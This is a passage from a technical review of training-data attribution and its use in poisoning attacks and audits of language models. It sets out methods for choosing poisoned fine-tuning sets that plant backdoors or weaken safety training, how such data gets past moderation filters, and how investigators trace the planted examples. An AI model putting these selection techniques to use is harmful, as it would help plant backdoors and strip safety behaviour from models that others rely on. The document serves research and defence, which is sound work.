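- When they simulated planted comments on such pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text.
- Of those, 5.5% passed the filters that one open-model developer uses to remove low-quality pages.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

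That estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The researchers ran no live tests, so they could not measure how many sites would have blocked automated comments. The figure of 250 also comes from Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged about 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words). The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so a page with one planted comment contains much less poisoned text than one of those documents.

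Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured that company in 71.5% of test comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three.

Attribution would not help an attacker get comments onto pages or past the filters. It might help them find text whose effect lasts through instruction tuning, where the unguided attack was weakest. Neither study compares planting text with and without attribution, and Infusion's weak results on text give little reason to expect a large gain from current methods.

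### A direct comparison in fine-tuning

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for fine-tuning. They planted three backdoors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. Each was meant to make the model respond to a trigger in one of three ways: refusing ordinary requests, answering with a destructive computer command, or agreeing to harmful requests. They kept the trigger, target behaviour, clean data and number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples they planted. That choice alone moved the attack success rate between 3% and 80% across the three tasks.

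Most of the tests used small versions of the tasks, with two to five poisoned examples among 100 to 200 clean ones. The attacker chose from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates. TRAK, the main attribution method in the tests, estimates influence from compressed gradients, and its best variant also uses similarity between the model's hidden states.

| How the attacker chose the set | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
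|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average set | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| TRAK, best set found | 10 | 37% | 57% | 0% | 31% |
| TRAK's best variant, best set found | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| At random, best set found | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| TRAK's best variant, best set found | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Learned set scorer, best set found | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

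In the first three rows, the 24% is the average over random sets, while each TRAK figure is for the best of ten, so the gap of 7 to 16 percentage points can't be credited to influence scores alone. Muhamed and colleagues compared the methods fairly, with ten trials each, on full-size versions of the tasks with more clean data and longer training. Random choice averaged 34% and the best single influence method averaged 38%. Picking the better of two TRAK variants for each task raises the average to 49%, but an attacker would need extra trials to learn which variant to use.

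With 1,500 trials on the small tasks, random choice and influence ranking both averaged 56%, but influence ranking was 19 points better on refusal and 8 and 11 points worse on the other two tasks. On a smaller model, SmolLM-360M, TRAK kept an advantage even with 1,500 trials, at 54% against about 45% for random search. Influence scores can therefore still help an attacker who has many trials, but not reliably.

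The scores probably help most when the attacker can run only a few trials. On the small refusal task, 82% of random sets had no effect, so an attacker choosing at random would need five or six trials on average to find one that worked even slightly. Even a roughly correct ranking can save some of those trials. After hundreds of trials, the attacker will probably have found a good set by chance without the scores.

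Most attackers on small fine-tuning jobs can run enough trials. One run on the small tasks took about three minutes on a single processor, and Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a complete attack with 1,500 runs costs $75 to $150. A full-size run took about 40 minutes, and runs on much larger models would cost more. Influence scores could matter more for those models, but nobody has compared them with random choice at that scale. The attacker can also run trials on a cheap model and use the resulting set on another. Sets that the learned scorer chose for Llama-3-8B beat random sets on six of nine other models for two of the tasks, and on four of nine for the third.

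These tests probably overstate the value of choosing examples well. The researchers planted the smallest number of examples that had a noticeable effect, because the choice matters most when few are planted. An attacker who can plant more examples could improve the attack more simply by doing so.

### Why strong examples can make a weak set

An influence ranking scores each example separately, and the attacker plants those at the top. That works if the effects add up. Muhamed and colleagues split the success of a set $S$ into separate and joint effects, which amounts to

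$$\text{success}(S)\;=\;c+\sum_{i\in S} a_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} b_{ij}+\cdots$$

Here $c$ is the success rate with no poisoned examples, $a_i$ is the effect of example $i$ on its own, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of including both $i$ and $j$. A ranking uses only the $a_i$, so it misses both redundancy, where $b_{ij}$ is negative and two examples together do less than the sum of their separate effects, and complementarity, where $b_{ij}$ is positive and they do more.

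Suppose an attacker can plant two of four examples. A and B each raise the success rate by 10 points alone but by only 12 together, so their $b$ (the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains) is −8. C and D each raise it by 8 points alone but by 30 together, so their $b$ is +14. An attacker who ranks the examples by their separate gains picks A and B and expects a gain of 20 points, but gets 12 and never learns that C and D would have given 30.

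Interactions in the real tasks were at least this strong. On the small refusal task, the researchers built up a set one example at a time, testing every possible addition. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually succeeded only 49% of the time together, and four copies of the best one never succeeded.

The individual scores were also often wrong. The researchers measured the effect of each candidate alone, and the rank correlation between these effects and TRAK's scores was 0.52 on refusal, 0.23 on command and −0.17 on compliance. The negative correlation helps explain why TRAK's sets failed completely on compliance, where random sets averaged 28%. A more accurate method would correct these errors, but adding up its scores would still ignore the interactions.

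A third problem appears when the attacker searches more candidates for high scores. Each score is the true effect plus an error, so the top of a long list fills with candidates whose errors are large and positive. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool for SmolLM-360M from 900 candidates to 50,000, the scores of the sets TRAK chose rose, but the success of the best of its top ten sets fell from 36% to 16%. The learned scorer improved from 60% to 68% on the same pools, so the larger pool did contain better sets.

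A defender can't rely on this effect. In the same study, editing poisoned text to raise its TRAK score roughly doubled the score on all three tasks. Attack success stayed between 9% and 13% on two tasks but rose from 38% to 69% on refusal.

None of the influence methods in these tests used metagradients, so the small gain of TRAK and similar methods over random choice is weak evidence about tools such as MAGIC. The metagradient attack on images recalculated its derivative after every change, which accounts for some interactions between changes. A developer of a metagradient tool would need to rerun the comparison against random choice using that tool.

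### Whether the learned scorer counts as attribution

The most successful method in the table is a small language model that uses the text of a whole set of poisoned examples to predict how well the attack will work. It is trained on the results of earlier trial runs. It then ranks a very large number of candidate sets, and the attacker tests only the top few. With 1,500 trials it averaged 77%, 21 points above both random choice and the influence ranking.

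The scorer also needs no access to the target's gradients, parameters or other internals. Muhamed and colleagues used it on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial service that accepts training data and returns access to the fine-tuned model. With 200 trials, the scorer reached 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. They could not run the gradient-based methods through this service.

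The gain was smaller where random choice already did well. In a test with a shopping agent, the scorer reached 91% success, and the best of 750 random sets reached 84%. The attacks could also be fragile. Doubling the clean data cut the success of the scorer's sets to 0% under the strictly repeatable training used in the main tests. Some runs with ordinary, randomised training still reached up to 71%.

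If this scorer counts as an attribution method, attribution adds 21 points to the attacker's gain on the small tasks with 1,500 trials. If only influence scores count, attribution adds nothing on average.

The scorer counts as attribution by the usual definition, because it predicts the effect of adding particular training examples. Muhamed and colleagues describe it as a kind of datamodel, which is the fitted predictor in retraining-based attribution. One could even compute an example's influence score by taking the scorer's prediction for a set that includes the example and subtracting its prediction for the same set without it.

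The objection is that the scorer differs greatly from the tools whose release is usually debated. It covers one behaviour at a time and relies on training runs that its user carries out, so it can't trace the behaviour of a finished model whose training nobody can repeat. It uses no Hessian, gradient store or saved checkpoints, so withholding those would not have prevented any of the 21 points.

The objection doesn't change the definition, but it does matter for a release decision. Attribution adds something to poisoning, but the scorer's success shouldn't count against an influence-function library that contributed nothing to it. A reviewer should ask whether the tool predicts the effect of whole sets, and whether it needs fewer trials to do so than an attacker would otherwise need. A tool with both properties deserves caution even if its developers don't call it attribution.

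Muhamed and colleagues have released their code, so an attacker with 1,500 trials can now reach about 77% on tasks like these with existing tools. A new influence method would help that attacker only if it beat that figure or improved the scorer itself.

### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety training

Attribution could also help an attacker make the planted data harder to notice. Fine-tuning a chat model on openly harmful examples undoes its safety training, but a moderation filter can catch them. Some researchers have used attribution to find harmless-looking examples with a similar effect.

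In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from each of two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, after removing openly harmful entries. With random examples, the model gave harmful help on 13% of test requests for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly. With examples chosen by gradient similarity, the figures rose to 66.5% and 53.3%. Choosing examples by the similarity of the model's hidden states, without gradients, gave 71% and 31.8%, so gradients clearly helped on only one of the datasets. A set of 100 openly harmful examples reached 65.8%. Selection would therefore add almost nothing for an attacker whose data nobody checks, but it could help a great deal if the data has to pass a filter.

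*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from selecting examples with self-influence, a score for how strongly an example affects the model's error on that same example. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the model averaged 3.47 after fine-tuning on examples selected from the Alpaca dataset and 3.71 for Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 after random selection. Two commercial moderation tools flagged fewer of the selected examples than of a standard harmful dataset.

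The advantage looks much smaller on newer models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected. On one standard set of harmful requests, average harmfulness was 1.20, 1.59 and 1.04 on the same kind of scale, compared with 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00 after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Wang and colleagues also built a harmless-looking dataset without attribution. Models fine-tuned on it averaged 2.56, 2.82 and 2.08. The comparison is uneven because their dataset had 1,000 examples and the selected one only 100. But a moderation model flagged none of the 1,000, so an attacker without an attribution tool can already get past this kind of filter and weaken these newer models more than the selected examples did.

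## Measure what the method adds to safety audits and poisoning investigations

The tool's benefit to auditors, like its benefit to attackers, should be measured against what they could do without it. If a keyword search would have led an investigator to the same training examples, the tool added nothing to the audit that could offset its risks. In tests so far, attribution has worked better on examples that an attacker planted than on bad behaviour that nobody planned.

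### How an investigation works

An investigation that uses attribution usually has five steps:

1. Define the bad behaviour as a query.
2. Score every training example against that query.
3. Read the highest-scoring examples and look for a plausible cause.
4. Remove or rewrite those examples, retrain the model and measure the behaviour again.
5. Repeat the retraining with the same number of examples chosen at random, and again with examples chosen by a simple method such as keyword search.

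Influence formulas need the query to be a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. For a single bad answer, that number can be the log-probability the model gives to the answer. A broader fault needs a query that covers many answers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the log-probabilities of model answers to 300 questions.

The Bergson library, from Quirke and colleagues, can also build a query from ratings. The investigator has the model answer one prompt several times, and a second model rates how strongly each answer shows the fault. Suppose four answers get ratings of 0, 0, 0 and 4. Subtracting the average, 1, leaves weights of −1, −1, −1 and 3. The query gradient combines the four answers' gradients using these weights, so a training example scores high if it made the worst answer more likely relative to the others.

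Reading the top examples can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that people who read such lists miss patterns, disagree with each other and tend to find what they expect. Retraining without the top examples is a better test, but only if it is compared with retraining without randomly chosen examples, because training on less data can change a behaviour whichever examples are missing. Luo and colleagues also kept the order of the training data fixed, so that reshuffling could not explain the differences between runs.

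### Why ordinary scores miss planted examples

A poisoning investigation often starts from one wrong output, such as a vision model reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed that planted examples often don't come top of an influence ranking, even though they must have had a strong effect if only a few of them caused the error.

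Hammoudeh and Lowd trained an image classifier to tell frogs from airplanes with 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Models trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while models trained with them always answered "airplane", so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Hammoudeh and Lowd then scored each attribution method on how well it ranked the zeros above the photographs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.015. Influence functions scored 0.029.

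The chain rule shows why. If $a$ is the model's output for a training example, the example's gradient is a product:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\;=\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial a$ shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the example's label. In a two-class model its size is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. This is 0.1 for an example fitted with 90% confidence and 0.0001 for one fitted with 99.99% confidence, so the second example's score is a thousand times smaller even if both affect the output $a$ in the same way.

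Planted examples tend to have this problem because they share a simple pattern that the model learns quickly. In the experiment, the model's typical error on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude smaller than on the photographs. Each zero looked unimportant because the model had already learned the same thing from the other 149.

Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for this by dividing every gradient by its own length, which they call renormalisation. Their best method does this at several checkpoints saved during training and adds up the results. Apart from a constant, the score is

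$$\text{GAS}(z,q)\;=\;\sum_t \eta_t\;\frac{g_t(z)^{\top}g_t(q)}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(q)\rVert}$$

where $g_t(z)$ and $g_t(q)$ are the gradients of the training example and the query at checkpoint $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that point. The fraction measures only whether the two gradients point the same way. On the zeros, this score reached 0.977, compared with 0.309 for the same method without renormalisation. Renormalising an influence function at the final checkpoint raised its score only to 0.215, so an investigator who has a record of the training run may do much better than one who has just the finished model.

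They then tested the method on four published attacks. Starting from one affected input, they removed the training examples with unusually high scores, retrained, and repeated this until the model got that input right.

| Attack | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in image classification | 87.6% | 0.50% |
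| Poisoning of a text classifier | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Poisoning of an image classifier | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure continues until the attack fails on the chosen input, so the fact that it failed there every time is not evidence for the method. The small loss of clean data is better evidence. In the text test, the attacker had planted 50 examples among 67,349 clean ones, and the investigators removed nearly all of the 50 along with about 13 clean examples. The repair also weakened the attack on inputs they had not analysed. The speech backdoor's overall success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%.

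The same scores can help an investigator who doesn't yet know which input the attacker targeted. A targeted input has an unusual number of very influential training examples, so Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked test inputs by how far their highest scores stood out from the rest. This ranking identified the targets of three of the attacks almost perfectly. For the poisoned image classifier, the targeted image ranked first about three-quarters of the time.

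### Comparing scores before and after changing the input

A high score doesn't distinguish a planted image from an ordinary image that supports the same prediction. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, address this by changing the affected input and checking which scores fall. They pair the input with a random label, then blur it, rotate it or shift its colours. For training example $z_i$ and altered input $g_j(q)$, they compute

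$$\Delta_{ij}\;=\;\text{score}(z_i,\,g_j(q))-\text{score}(z_i,\,q)$$

A planted example gets its score from the link between a hidden pattern and the attacker's label. The alterations break that link, so the score drops sharply nearly every time. The scores of most clean examples show no consistent change, but some drop by chance, so one alteration is a poor test. Li and colleagues therefore flag an example only if its score falls past a set threshold for almost all of the alterations.

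The method was tested on three attacks against image classifiers, each on two datasets. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with 500 planted images among 50,000. For each method, it lists the share of planted images found, then the share of flagged images that were planted.

| Method | Faint pattern over the whole image | Faint pattern, labels left correct | Patch in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
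| TRAK | 71% / 1.4% | 50% / 1.0% | 94% / 1.9% |
| EK-FAC | 100% / 2.9% | 17% / 0.8% | 67% / 2.8% |
| Activation clustering (no attribution) | 99% / 2.2% | 93% / 2.1% | 95% / 2.2% |
| Δ-Influence | 100% / 13.3% | 19% / 3.3% | 99% / 17.6% |

EK-FAC's main weakness here is false alarms. It flagged about 17,000 images, a third of the dataset, to find all 500 with the whole-image pattern. Δ-Influence, which uses EK-FAC scores, flagged about 3,800. Removing the images flagged by Δ-Influence and retraining cut the attack's success rate below 5% in all six tests, compared with three each for EK-FAC and activation clustering. Activation clustering looks for a suspicious group within each class and doesn't need an affected input, so part of Δ-Influence's advantage over it may come from having more information.

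The middle column shows that an investigator doesn't always need to find every planted image. Δ-Influence found only 19% of the planted images with correct labels, but removing those ended the attack. When Li and colleagues removed the other 81%, the attack still succeeded every time, so it depended on the images that Δ-Influence had found. The whole-image pattern was harder to repair because nearly all of the planted images had to be removed.

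The choice of query also matters. Someone who has found one planted image might use it as the query to search for others. On CIFAR-10 with the correctly labelled attack, doing so left the attack's success rate at 100%, while using the misclassified test image as the query reduced it to zero. More affected inputs help too. On a dataset of larger photographs, using five affected inputs instead of one raised the share of correct flags for the patch attack from 49% to 67%. Plain EK-FAC also stopped every attack on that dataset, where 10% of the training images were poisoned, but it discarded more clean images. With the patch attack, the model repaired using EK-FAC was 69% accurate, compared with 80% for Δ-Influence.

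Some investigators need to know who supplied the planted data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) considers organisations that train a model together without showing each other their data. It gives each contributor a score based only on their most relevant examples, because a malicious contributor may supply mostly clean data, which would hide the planted part in an average. The alternative of removing each contributor's data in turn to see whether the error disappears can fail if two contributors supply copies of the same planted examples, because either set is enough to cause the error. The researchers aim for very few false positives, since a wrong accusation could have legal consequences.

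### Behaviour that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a hard test for attribution methods because the bad answers may have little in common with the training examples that caused them.

Kowal and colleagues argue that a single bad answer makes a poor query for a broad trait. In one of their examples, a model asked about revenge recommended a weapon and mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food among the most influential themes for that answer. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the output $f(q,\theta)$ in the influence formula with $v^{\top}a(q,\theta)$, where $a$ is the model's internal activations at one layer and $v$ is a direction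 in those activations that represents a trait such as "evil". With this change, the top themes for the same answer included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on four datasets that were each half harmless and half bad. They then ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. This substantially lowered the model's "evil" rating on every dataset, and Concept Influence consistently did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-scoring 10–20% could make the model worse than training on everything. With insecure code, the rating was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected part. The same ranking can therefore be used to clean a dataset or to concentrate its worst content.

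Much simpler scores sometimes worked equally well. Kowal and colleagues show that Concept Influence reduces to measuring how strongly an example's own activations point along $v$ if one ignores the Hessian and makes some further approximations. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. The shortcut did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but when the bad data consisted of mathematics problems containing mistakes, it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. The gradient-based methods did better on that data.

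On a real dataset of assistant conversations, the shortcut was the best method tested. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an "evil" rating of 0.8. A developer could get that benefit without an influence-function library.

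Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier use of Bergson, with the ratings-based query, to trace emergent misalignment. Removing the examples it found reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, and in some cases more. WildGuard may be a weak baseline for this task. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which also compares against WildGuard, reports that the model correctly labelled every bad training example as harmful, but that its confidence scores were not calibrated for ranking those examples against each other. The researchers think better baselines may exist.

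### A map of hazardous text

Another Bergson case study traced a capability to individual tokens. Quirke and colleagues began with a language model from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a project that filters hazardous biology out of pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection of hazardous text that accompanies WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. They used MAGIC to estimate how much each token had improved the model's answers on the test's biosecurity questions.

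Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the model's typical probability for the right answer fell by about 6% with the targeted removal and 0.3% with the random one. The ranking was therefore much better than chance, but removing the top tokens left most of the capability in place. Quirke and colleagues report no comparison with a keyword list or a classifier, so the result doesn't show how much attribution adds to ordinary filtering.

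A developer could use such a map to delete or rewrite the few passages that teach hazardous knowledge and keep the rest of a useful document, but someone who wanted that knowledge could use it to find the same passages. In Deep Ignorance, EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models on 300 million tokens of specialist papers to see whether the missing knowledge would return. The models improved but stayed noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little. A published map could weaken that protection by showing those people which data to collect.

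The risk depends on what the map covers. Here, someone else had already gathered most of the hazardous text, so the map only sorted a known collection. It sorted the text by value for a multiple-choice test, which is a rough guide to practical danger. A map of a general pretraining dataset would reveal more, because finding the hazardous text there is much of the work. Quirke and colleagues released the library but not the final products of the experiment.

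### When removing influential examples changes little

These successes all involve data that someone planted or deliberately gathered. In ordinary fine-tuning data, influential examples can be much less useful. Luo and colleagues studied how four open models, with one to seven billion parameters, learn to respond that a question has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on this behaviour, then selected the 1,600 predicted to strengthen it most and the 1,600 predicted to weaken it most. They retrained after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or replacing their responses.

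Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had unstable effects, which were no more reliable than those of making the same change to random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing more examples or using larger weights did not help. Rewriting responses worked in both directions. The seven-billion-parameter model originally declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. Rewriting 1,600 random responses as admissions of ignorance raised that to 50%, and rewriting those at the two ends of the ranking raised it to 60% and 63%. The model also became somewhat more likely to decline questions it could have answered.

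Deleting an example only removes what its original response taught the model, while rewriting it also teaches something new. The prompt in one example near the bottom of the ranking asks whether two pieces of music are similar or whether the model doesn't know, and the original response gives an answer anyway. Deleting this example removes one overconfident answer from 64,000 examples, but rewriting it also directly teaches the model the behaviour under study.

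Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied the method to refusals of harmful requests. The figures below are safety scores on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. The model trained on unchanged data scored 84.1%.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double the weight | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
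| Rewrite as refusals | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite as compliance | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

A defender may therefore do better to use a list of influential examples to choose which responses to correct than to treat it as a list of causes to delete. But the gain on HarmBench was under two percentage points. On a different test, of requests disguised to get past safety training, rewriting the top examples as refusals raised the score from 79% to 88%, while rewriting random ones had almost no effect. Rewriting the top examples also made the model refuse far too much, and its score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 52% to 25%.

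An attacker doesn't have to balance those goals. Rewriting random responses as compliance lowered the HarmBench score by 21 points, and choosing the examples by influence lowered it by another 21. That added gain is substantial but inconsistent. On the disguised requests, the best influence-selected set did only about one point more damage than the random set. The attacker would also need to replace 1,600 responses in someone else's fine-tuning data. In this experiment the replacements were stock sentences of agreement, which a reviewer could easily spot.

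The results are still more worrying than those of Infusion, an attack that made small edits to training documents and lost most of its effect on text. Rewriting whole responses strongly affected language models, and the effect lasted through the fine-tuning run. Rankings computed on the smallest model also usually beat random choice on the other three, which included models from different families. Reusing these rankings would save a developer computing time, but it would also let an attacker choose examples with a small proxy model.

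Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), add evidence that a behaviour's cause may not lie in the fine-tuning data at all. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3, an open language model, on 25,000 examples and looked for the source of seven habits, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by each of several methods, including EK-FAC. No method reliably beat random removal, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model use it less.

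Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had learned them earlier, and that almost any training as an assistant brought them out. If so, an investigator who searches only the last stage of training would miss the source of the habits. However, Rosser and Lee used a small, inexpensive version of the training process, and part of their evidence is disputed. They found that removing bold formatting from the training documents did not reduce the model's use of bold, but a commenter on their post reported a quick replication in which removing it from the right documents did.

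### Comparison with classifiers and simple search

Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on the mix caused emergent misalignment. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
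|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The problem fell by about a third with EK-FAC, but judging by the random row, random removal accounts for most of that drop. The influence scores added less than two percentage points. The probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the judge, an ordinary language model that rated each document against a description of the behaviour, both did far better. By the standard used for attackers, EK-FAC's added gain here is negative, because an auditor would have done better with the probe or the judge.

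Other work also favours simple methods for this kind of problem. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that, after preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some requests it used to refuse. Probes traced this harmful behaviour to particular examples in the preference data, and retraining without those examples significantly reduced it. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier research in which BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, equalled or beat influence methods at tracing facts to their sources.

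Simple methods don't always use less compute. For the behaviours that Rosser and Lee compared, the judge used the most compute to score the data, because it had to reread every document for each behaviour. EK-FAC came second, but most of its compute went into a preparatory step that serves any number of behaviours. Probes used much less compute than the judge. Retraining used more than the scoring, so a developer who properly tests every list by retraining will save little compute by choosing a lighter scoring method.

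A judge does well on risky financial advice because its flaws are obvious. It has far fewer signs to detect when the planted data look normal, as with the faint image patterns and correct labels that Δ-Influence dealt with. Harmless-looking text that weakens safety training poses a similar problem, and moderation filters often miss it. Attribution also did better than a probe at choosing which responses to rewrite. When Luo and colleagues compared nine selection methods on their smallest model, influence scores had the largest lasting effect. The probe did well early in training when the aim was to weaken the behaviour, but its advantage faded.

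Auditors are therefore likely to gain most when a reader can't recognise the bad data, and researchers have tested this mainly on images and small classifiers. The comparison by Luo and colleagues did not include a language-model judge, and the one by Rosser and Lee used bad examples that a judge could easily identify. A developer who cites a method's value to auditors as a reason to release it should test it against a judge and a probe on planted text that looks harmless.

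## Decide what attribution can prove in a copyright dispute

A safety auditor can treat an attribution score as a lead and test it by retraining. A copyright claimant has to convince a judge, often without seeing the training data. The evidence a claimant needs depends on which of four claims they are making:

1. The developer collected the work.
2. The developer trained the model on it.
3. The model can reproduce it.
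4. Training on it changed a particular output.

Proving one of these does not prove the others. A developer may collect a novel and then filter it out before training. A model may train on the novel without repeating a sentence from it, or may repeat a famous passage it learned from book reviews. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for images and video, which is to judge each method by the claim it can support.

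| Claim | Technique | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | Search the dataset or its documentation | The developer removed the work before training |
| Trained on | Membership inference, or marks that the owner planted in advance | An unseen work looks familiar to the model because it resembles the training data |
| Reproduced | Prompt the model and compare its output with the work | The prompt supplied the text, or the model learned it from another source |
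| Changed an output | Influence scores, ideally checked by retraining | The score reflects similarity or noise, or misses a work with many copies |

Claimants often have to rely on evidence for a claim related to the one they need to prove. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case in which thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models, the plaintiffs relied on public documentation of datasets and targeted queries to the model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes these as proxies for inspecting which works were used to train each model.

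### Finding word-for-word matches

The Allen Institute for AI makes the training data of its OLMo language models public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the parts of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in that data. For one of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

It is fast because the researchers sorted the text in advance. They built a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. If the whole training text were "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

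- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

Suppose the model's answer is "on the cat". It would fall between "mat" and "on the mat" in the list. Entries that share the most opening words sort next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. "On the mat" shares two words, so the longest match from the first word of the answer is "on the". The tool repeats the lookup from the second word, which gives "the cat", and from the third, which gives "cat". It drops "cat" because "the cat" already contains it.

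The tool then keeps the matches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about 23 for an answer of typical length. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by keyword similarity to the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, search and retrieval averaged 4.46 seconds per answer.

Liu and colleagues designed their tool's display for curious users, and a litigant could easily misread it. If more than ten documents contain a phrase, the tool shows ten at random, so a claimant's book may be in the data but missing from the list. Matches stop at the end of a sentence, so a copied page would appear as a series of separate matches. Paraphrases don't appear. An expert witness would need to search the same index without these limits.

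Even a complete search would not show that a training document caused an output, and Liu and colleagues warn users against reading the matches that way. In one of their examples, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure". The tool matched the phrase to fan fiction about hobbits. The model could have learned it from that document, another one or many together, or put the common words together itself. The match is therefore good evidence that the fan fiction was in the training data, but weak evidence that it influenced the story.

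### What an influence score would add

An influence score addresses the fourth claim directly because it estimates how the output would have changed if the work had not been in the training data. Liu and colleagues did not use influence functions because running them on trillions of tokens takes too much compute. Even if a developer could run them at that scale, a court would have good reasons to give the result little weight.

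A popular novel may appear in the training data many times, in full copies and in long quotations. Scores for single examples don't account for this redundancy, so the expert would have to find every copy and estimate the effect of removing them all together.

A court will most likely face a finished model that nobody can retrain. Attribution scores are also least reliable in that situation, because the most accurate methods need a reproducible training run. Opposing experts could get conflicting results by using different methods.

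Even a high LDS doesn't give the probability that a particular work changed a particular output. US judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and influence scores don't have one. *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025), a review of the law and technology, also concludes that complete, deterministic attribution is not yet possible.

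Influence scores can help an expert decide which documents to examine. If the dispute concerns a small fine-tuning run, the expert can also retrain the model several times with and without the disputed work. A low score should not clear a developer, because a developer can infringe copyright by copying a work even if it had no noticeable effect on the model.

### How courts have treated the evidence

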